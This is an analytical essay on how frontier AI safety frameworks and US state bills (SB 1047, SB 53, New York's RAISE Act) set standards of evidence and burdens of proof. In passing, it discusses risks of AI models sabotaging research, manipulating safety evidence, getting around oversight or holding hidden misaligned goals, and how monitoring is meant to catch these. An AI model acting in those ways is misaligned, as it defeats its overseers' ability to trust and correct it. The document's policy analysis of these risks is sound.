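The safeguards for new weapons must meet "a higher standard" than those for known ones. This standard covers how well the safeguards resist attack, and the developer still needs to give only a "strong argument" that they resist it.

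The evidence required becomes stricter in the two thresholds about the models' own behaviour. While sabotage is only plausible, the case can be fairly simple and rely on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need evidence from monitoring, access restrictions, and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. Once research is automated, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. Anthropic then calls for "very high evidentiary standards", including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

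Here the evidence has to be stronger partly because its source has become less trustworthy, so it would need to be stronger even if the possible harm stayed the same. The pause letter gave a different reason, that worse outcomes call for more confidence.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. In a separate column on its own plans, Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. Its commitment is therefore weakest at the threshold where it asks for the strongest evidence.

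The trigger for that last threshold is also demanding. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if it determines that its models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. Doubling here means that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. Unlike the sabotage threshold, which applies if sabotage is merely plausible, this one requires somebody to conclude that the change has happened or is coming, so a company that is unsure stays below it.

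The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether an argument is strong, and nobody outside the company has to agree. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. If the company's case depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it.

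Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, though the trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements within 30 days of receiving the report, but they cannot stop anything. Anthropic concedes that companies' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

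### The pledge that version 3.0 dropped

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a much more conditional one.

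Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable as long as rivals would carry on, but every company in the race can make it, and each one that does adds to the others' excuse for continuing. It also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, whose promise to stop does not depend on what competitors do. The commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why in public, which Anthropic did, but it is doubtful that this allowance was meant to cover the promise to stop.

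Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match them.

If Anthropic instead has an extremely capable model and thinks, without being sure, that a less careful rival is about six months behind, neither commitment applies. The company needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors to trigger a delay, but to end one in the first situation it only has to stop believing that it has a significant lead. Doubt about rivals therefore counts in favour of continuing, whereas in the early versions doubt about the company's own safeguards counted in favour of stopping.

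In return, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to disclose more. In its Risk Reports, the company must state when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The old policy did not require Anthropic to publish this. The disclosure helps voters and legislators if they act on it.

Opinions on the change differ sharply. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on in important decisions, and that this makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. In a companion post, he concludes that because the company can change the policy at any time and asks only for a "strong argument", "the central principle is trust". An Anthropic employee defends the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible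 Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although readers could easily think it was binding. Both can be right, because people still rely on a promise that has an escape clause when they make plans.

The company had begun to weaken its commitments earlier. The 2023 version also committed it to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but later versions dropped this commitment. Companies will find it harder to accept evidence that they need to pause if they have not budgeted for it.

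In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market flotation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which was written in Swedish by AI. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Since version 3.1 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when none of its commitments requires it. The pause shows that a company can pause releases without a binding rule. But pausing general release does not by itself end internal use, where Anthropic expects the greatest near-term risk of sabotage.

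### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate document to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI tests for a short list of dangerous abilities, including biological and cyber ones. To get on the list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people can already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Because a risk must be measurable, OpenAI's framework requires no evidence about dangers that lack a good test, such as slow manipulation of public opinion.

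OpenAI's framework sets two capability tiers, High and Critical. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." For a Critical model, it must also have those safeguards during development, since a model that dangerous could do harm before release. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

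The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework came closer to setting a limit on risk. OpenAI scored each model with its safeguards in place, and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The current version classifies a model's capabilities, then requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk. This avoids combining capabilities and safeguards in one score, but the amount of risk allowed now depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

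Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below each level, which is meant to be triggered before a model can reach the level between rounds of testing. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan, according to the text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). If a model reaches a misuse level, general release must wait until the appropriate body decides that the safety case is "adequate".

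| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter duties | One of four capability thresholds | High or Critical capability | A Critical Capability Level, with an earlier alert |
| What the company must then show | That attackers, insiders or the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely | That its safeguards work | A safety case for each level the model has reached |
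| Word for "enough" | "strong" | "sufficiently" | "adequate" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after advice | A corporate governance body |

All three companies demand more as capability grows, mostly more safeguards. Only Anthropic's text explicitly describes stricter evidence, and it does so as a recommendation to the industry. Google DeepMind comes closest to making evidence a condition of release, because a reviewer must find the written argument adequate, but that reviewer works for the company.

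### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Tests of dangerous capabilities often end without a clear answer, and the rule for such cases can matter more than the threshold. A model with an unclear result avoids stricter duties if they apply only once tests show that it has a dangerous ability, but moves to the stricter tier if they apply whenever the company cannot rule the ability out. At least for the choice of tier, the second rule answers the objection in *Taking control* that policies built on capability tests reverse the burden of proof.

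Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company's tests detect this ability in four out of five models that have it and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the ability, and the tests would miss 6 of them. The other 70 would pass correctly. So 6 of the 76 models with clean results, or about 8%, would still have the ability.

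For the next generation, experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 60% before testing. With the same tests, 12 of the 52 models with clean results would be dangerous, or about 23%, so a clean result is less reassuring than before. If "ruled out" means a remaining chance of 1% or less, the tests can miss no more than about 1 in 40 dangerous models in the first generation and about 1 in 150 in the second. Such a rule therefore becomes stricter as models improve, as long as the company keeps the meaning of "ruled out" fixed.

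In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

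The same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but noted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It did not move the model to the stricter tier and instead published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This halfway measure is sensible because it produces most of the evidence the stricter tier would call for while avoiding a doubtful verdict. But under this approach "difficult to rule out" and "cannot rule out" have different consequences, and the company decides which phrase describes its own model.

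OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the work would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks. One case cannot show how often this precaution is unnecessary.

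OpenAI began a restricted release two days after the declaration. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Because OpenAI had accepted that the model could do great harm, its case for release depended on showing that the refusals would hold and that the testers were trustworthy. The "cannot rule out" rule determines which tier applies when evidence about capability is missing, but it doesn't specify what happens when evidence about the safeguards is missing.

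The phrase is also vague. Taken literally, it would put every model in the top tier, because nobody can rule anything out. A looser reading is that the company's experts still have some doubts, and they may have fewer when the company is under commercial pressure. The precaution also has drawbacks. Stricter filters turn away legitimate biologists and security researchers, and a company that assumes a model has an ability may stop testing for it and never find out how far past the threshold the model is.

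### Evidence before training continues

Most of these duties take effect around release. METR found that companies' policies also schedule tests during training, but a test that finds something alarming is useful only if somebody knows what result would justify continuing. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has a much riskier internal model, so the model may already be in use when the analysis appears. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the new laws, covers internal deployment in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

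OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, addresses safety evidence during training. Before the finished model exists, the developer has to argue from earlier models, small trial runs and the partly trained model, and all three can mislead if an ability appears suddenly. One workable arrangement is to permit training only as far as the next checkpoint. The developer shows that the model will remain safe to train until then, tests it at the checkpoint, and makes the case again before continuing. Each claim is much narrower than one about the finished model, so existing evidence is more likely to support it.

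Reviewers are also under more pressure during a training run than before a release. Before a release, the company has a finished product to inspect and can delay it for a few weeks. Reviewing a training run leaves expensive computers idle. If the reviewers answer to the executives paying for those computers, they need either unusual independence or a stopping rule written before the run begins. Without such a rule, the company will probably treat an unclear result in the middle of a run as permission to continue.

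### Beliefs stated as facts

The strongest criticism of the frameworks comes from three staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* for themselves, not for the institute. In 2025 they reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none states how much remaining risk the company will accept or has a process for assigning probabilities.

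One of their methods is to add qualifiers that the companies left out of their frameworks. When Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to", because the company's safeguards apply only to models that its tests identify as dangerous. The insertion matters because a rule that treats the test result as the truth makes no allowance for a dangerous model that passes.

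They also noticed that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a test that wrongly suggested danger but gave it no way to detect one that wrongly suggested safety. They question whether DeepMind means anything definite when it writes that it "cannot rule out" a risk. The phrase could refer to any chance above zero or to some specific level of confidence, and DeepMind could easily clarify which.

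The best example from Collman and colleagues concerns the risks that a company leaves out. Anthropic's framework of March 2025 required a "compelling case" that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. To leave persuasion out, Anthropic would have to argue that the chance of a catastrophe from it is below some stated figure.

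They want each company to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and to state how reliable its safeguards are, the error rates of its tests and how much risk it will accept. They expect honest figures to show that continuing is reckless, and they think this is why companies do not publish any. As they point out, a reader who is less pessimistic about AI can still accept much of the argument. Their argument is close to Koessler and colleagues' point that every release already implies a judgement about risk.

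The demand for an estimate of total risk is the weakest part of the criticism. Any estimate of the danger from unidentified risks would be close to a guess, and companies could use a reassuring one to deflect scrutiny. But the criticism that tests miss things has held up well, and companies in effect conceded it when they issued precautionary ratings in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the companies prefer judgement

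The early frameworks set more numerical requirements. Anthropic's first version called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would trigger while a model was still well short of a dangerous level, and for using 1% of the training computation to bring out a model's abilities. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced both with general requirements. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that one round of testing had finished three days late.

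The company said it made the change because the science of testing was too immature to predict the right size of buffer, specific methods went out of date, and a three-month schedule had pushed staff into frequent tests at the expense of better ones. It later found that listing the controls needed for future models was "overly rigid", and preferred to specify the kind of argument a developer should make.

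These reasons are sound but incomplete. A precise rule that measures the wrong thing does waste effort, but an outsider with the records could have checked each number that Anthropic removed. The company could have kept the numbers as minimum requirements and added judgement to them.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model would have dangerous goals in most situations without anyone noticing, to be "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence and grades each as supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Independent lines of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them does alone, but these four all depend on Anthropic's understanding of how its training works, so a single mistake could weaken several of them at once.

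A later claim is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose, pessimistically, that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe whenever mitigation fails. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 50 and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% gets a risk of 0.8%. Another who takes them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 70% gets 0.03%. The illustrative limit of 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mentioned lies between the two, so the first reader would reject the model and the second would approve it based on the same report.

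### Frameworks beside older standards

International risk management standards offer a middle way between relying on numbers alone and relying on judgement alone. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, for risk management in general, and ISO 14971, for medical devices.

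Under the standards, an organisation first defines acceptable risk in terms of likelihood and consequences, then compares its findings with that definition. The frameworks mostly start with capability thresholds and rarely explain why they were set where they were. Anthropic was among the most explicit, with safety levels loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous biological agents. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether equivalent tiers mean equivalent risk. Anthropic's fourth-level thresholds for weapons and for AI research might have represented very different chances of disaster. If so, using the same level for both would have required too much evidence in one area or too little in the other.

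Ziosi and colleagues also found little explanation of how companies use test results to judge risk. If a model correctly answers 40% of a set of virology questions, somebody has to decide what that implies about the chance of an attack and how to combine it with a red team's findings. The companies may well record this reasoning internally, but outsiders can't tell what standard of evidence they apply. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require companies to specify in advance what each result can lead to, who takes part in the decision, and how they will handle insufficient evidence.

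The standards also have weaknesses compared with the frameworks. The general ones rarely include an equivalent of the frameworks' early-warning tests, which trigger a deeper investigation when a model shows the first signs of a dangerous ability. They predate general-purpose AI and assume that a product has an intended use, and ISO reviews them only every five years. Several generations of models can appear in that time, so a standard that fixed a test or a pass mark would soon be out of date. A standard would last longer if it required companies to justify their thresholds and say what they do with an unclear result, because those duties don't depend on what the models can do.

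## US state bills: from reasonable assurance to published safety frameworks

Company frameworks are voluntary, but several American states have tried to write similar requirements into law, starting with California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

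The bill went through ten amended versions between March and August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists most of them by date. The amendments changed what a developer had to show.

| Version (2024) | What the developer must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | It can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability | The developer, which certifies its conclusion to a new state body |
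| 5 June | It can give "reasonable assurance" that the model has no such capability | The same |
| Late June | Its safety protocol gives "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer and, from 2028, an accredited auditor |
| Final, August | It took "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk | A court, if the Attorney General sues |

### Excluding a possibility

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow a reasonable margin for safety, consider what others might do to the model later, and count abilities that appeared only after outside experts had deliberately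 trained the model further to bring them out.

This is an inability argument, and the developer bears the burden of proof. A developer that could not make the argument could still train the model if it secured the model against theft, was able to shut it down, and wrote and followed a safety protocol. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the argument. It had to refrain from training or releasing the model only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A model whose risk was in doubt therefore fell into the stricter tier, much as it does under the companies' "cannot rule out" rules.

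The developer would have made the determination itself and certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a proposed Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have reviewed developers' annual reports and advised the Attorney General, but it could not approve or reject a determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explains that the Attorney General could ask a court to shut down or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

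In mid-April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The new name describes the legal effect (fewer duties) and no longer suggests that anyone has found the model safe.

### What "reasonable assurance" meant

The California Legislature's June 5 version of the bill replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". Read strictly, the older phrase covers even remote possibilities, and the new one was probably meant to sound more achievable. The April version already used "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol, so the change also gave the bill a single standard.

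The definition says only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer could infer that 99.99% confidence was not required, but not whether 95% or 75% would be enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of assurance, and they can apply it because detailed standards specify what to check. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to issue guidance that might have specified this for AI developers.

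A more precise clause made an exemption unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a standards body or a recognised testing organisation had identified it by the time of release. If, in March, one company published a better way to bring out a model's biological abilities, a competitor that tested with the old method and released its model in May could not have relied on the result. The evidence required would have risen as the science advanced, without any official having to rewrite the rule.

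That clause was removed along with the exemption later in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains why. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which developers had to train a model to learn whether it was exempt but could not train it until they knew. The committee also found it confusing to require an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky.

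The exemption did confuse people, but it did not create a catch-22. A developer without an exemption could train under the safety protocol and apply again afterwards. It could also qualify before training by showing that the model would be no more capable than an existing one that plainly lacked dangerous abilities. Removing the exemption took away one of the bill's better features, because developers of weak models no longer had an easier route than developers of strong ones.

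The committee's analysis quotes the pause letter's sentence about confidence that increases with the magnitude of a system's effects. Neither the committee's proposed text nor the final bill contains an equivalent.

The committee also tightened the ban on release. Under the June 5 text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the committee worried that "refrain" required developers only to try not to release it, so it changed the wording to "shall not." From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before release.

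### From the model to the developer's conduct

In August Wiener changed the standard to "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalties for perjury, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes the amendments as a response to industry advice. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credits Anthropic with many of them.

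*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* starts its explanation from the fact that models can surprise their developers. However hard a developer works, it may therefore be unable to give assurance about how a model will turn out, but it can still take care.

Suppose outside biologists spend six weeks trying to get a model to guide them through making a pathogen, and it fails at two of the twenty steps. They then estimate a 10% chance that a determined group could get the model past those steps.

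- Under the April wording, the developer could hardly claim to have excluded the possibility.
- Under the June 5 wording, it could argue that 90% confidence is reasonable assurance, though for mass casualties that looks thin.
- Under the August wording, a court would first ask whether six weeks of testing by outside experts, and the safeguards that followed, were what a careful developer would have done.

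California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill's final standard was therefore close to the one a developer would have faced in a lawsuit after a disaster. The bill added requirements for a written protocol, test records, and audits, and it allowed a state official to sue before anyone was hurt.

The care that counts as reasonable increases with the severity of the possible harm, although no clause in the bill states this. In a well-known formula from 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million. A developer that skips a $500,000 test that would have removed the risk has been careless, but it may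 skip a $5 million one. If the possible damage is $100 billion at the same probability, the expected loss is $10 million, and skipping the $5 million test is careless too. However, the formula depends on the probability of harm, which is the number people know least about for frontier AI.

The final text from the California Legislature lists four things for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compares with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Because of the comparison, the standard rises or falls with how careful competitors are.

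The ban on release survived in slightly weaker form. A developer could not release a model, or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The committee's version had said "can" instead of "will". Because the ban depended on the risk the model posed, a developer could in principle take every precaution and still violate it. The bill did not define "unreasonable".

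These changes also moved the burden of proof. In April, a developer with inconclusive evidence had to accept the heavier duties. By August, every developer had the same duties. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a developer had been careless or that a risk was unreasonable, so the developer would probably have won if the evidence was inconclusive.

As evidence, the developer would at least have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Within 30 days of release, and every year after that, a senior officer would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement covering the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. From 2026, two years earlier than in the committee's version, an independent auditor would also have checked compliance every year, but release would no longer have depended on the auditor's certificate.

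Fines for developers applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. The bill set no such condition for court orders, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a release before any harm occurred.

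### The veto

Both houses passed the final bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

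Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define that phrase, which presumably means measuring how fast capabilities are rising and basing rules on the results. He said a California-only law might well be justified, provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science". He cited federal guidance on "demonstrable risks" and the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks" as better examples.

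The objection to size thresholds is partly right, since compute is a crude measure, as Koessler and colleagues also argue. But if small models can also be dangerous, that is a reason to extend the bill to them rather than to leave large ones unregulated. The final text also required a state agency to update the thresholds every year from 2027 to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature, which partly provides the adaptability Newsom wanted. His point about settings applies better to an AI system that screens loan applications than to a general chatbot, which becomes dangerous when a user asks it for help with a weapon.

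In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence and warned that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions. He and Newsom were partly talking about different evidence, since the bill would have required developers to provide evidence about their own models, whereas Newsom asked the legislature for evidence that the danger justified the law.

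### SB 53: the developer writes the standard

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

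The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has reached them. It must also describe how the developer chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, and reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require the thresholds to be low, the safeguards to reach any level of reliability, or the evaluators to agree.

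When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

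SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable. In a hypothetical example, company A commits in its framework to release a biologically capable model only after 50 outside experts have tried for eight weeks to get past its safeguards and failed. Company B promises only "appropriate testing". Both then release similar models after ten people have tested them for two weeks. Company A has broken the law, but company B probably has not.

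The law thus gives developers a reason to make vague promises. SB 1047 would have countered this by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe their approach. Publication puts some pressure on developers to promise more, since journalists, customers and competitors can see that company B has promised less than company A.

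A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily when it dropped its pledge to pause. A developer that finds it cannot meet its own standard for the next model can therefore lower the standard and then release the model, as long as it discloses the change.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

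New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill required large developers to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also forbade them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

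Like the final SB 1047, this set a standard for the outcome, regardless of what the developer had promised. The state would have had to show, using records the developer had made, that the risk was unreasonable. The developer did not have to prove in advance that it was reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and presented the result as a common benchmark with California. The amended act follows SB 53 closely. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and drops the ban on deployment. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

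If a developer's own analysts had estimated a 2% chance that a new model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack, New York could have argued in court under the 2025 text that releasing the model was illegal. Under the amended act, the release complies if the developer follows its framework and describes the risk honestly.

### What the auditors check

In 2026 states began to add outside checks. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, and California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September.

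An auditor can check whether a developer met its legal duties, or whether meeting them was enough to make the model safe. What a compliance audit covers depends on the duties in the law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, so auditors reviewing compliance would have had to form some view of whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Where the only duty is to follow a published framework, a compliance auditor can give a clean report to a company whose framework promises only "appropriate testing".

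An annual audit also comes late for some models. If a developer releases a model in January and the auditor reports in December, people will have used the model for most of a year, and the developer may already have replaced it.

An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation applying had to submit a plan, and the Attorney General had to decide whether it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The factors included the qualifications of the applicant's staff, the rigour of its evaluation methods, and whether the plan would make developers exercise "heightened care" and follow standards based on best practice.

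Heightened care sounds stricter than the reasonable care in SB 1047, but the bill that required it left its meaning to each organisation's plan. Organisations would judge developers under plans the Attorney General had accepted, so those plans would mostly determine what counted as "acceptable mitigation". This could work well, because an organisation can update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers might look for the least demanding organisation, particularly if they paid its fees. The Attorney General could catch some of this by comparing how often each organisation refused certification.

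AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill about AI auditors' conduct. It would have required them to enrol with a state agency, given the public a way to report misconduct, and restricted conflicts of interest. These rules make an auditor's findings more believable but don't specify what the auditor should look for. Financial auditing has accounting standards for that purpose as well as independence rules, but AI auditors have no agreed standards for deciding when a safety argument is wrong.

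### Who owes evidence first

The disagreement between Newsom and Wiener is part of a wider dispute about whether lawmakers need firm evidence of harm before they can demand evidence of safety.

The International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma includes a case for waiting, which is that early rules may be the wrong ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) accepts this point in its analysis of SB 53. When it considered SB 1047 in 2024, for example, the committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless, or that models a tenth of the size might one day be dangerous. A legislature that regulates known harms, such as deepfakes, can at least see whether its rules are working.

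The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harms. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It recommends more transparency, outside risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. People often cite the report in support of waiting for harm before regulating, because Newsom commissioned it around the time of the veto and it calls for evidence-based policy, but it does not ask lawmakers to hold off until a disaster happens.

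In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against setting a high standard of evidence for regulation, though they do not dispute the value of evidence. They argue that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence about AI is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose about their own systems and researchers find it easier to study measurable, familiar harms than diffuse or unprecedented ones. A government that waits for evidence to accumulate will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

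The history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is stalling. The argument about skewed evidence is better, and it is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose frontier AI has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, far more than any regulator of nuclear plants would allow. The chance of ten years without one is still 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance would be about 99.9%. Because ten years without a catastrophe would be nearly as likely at either level of risk, a legislature would learn very little from them about which risk it faced.

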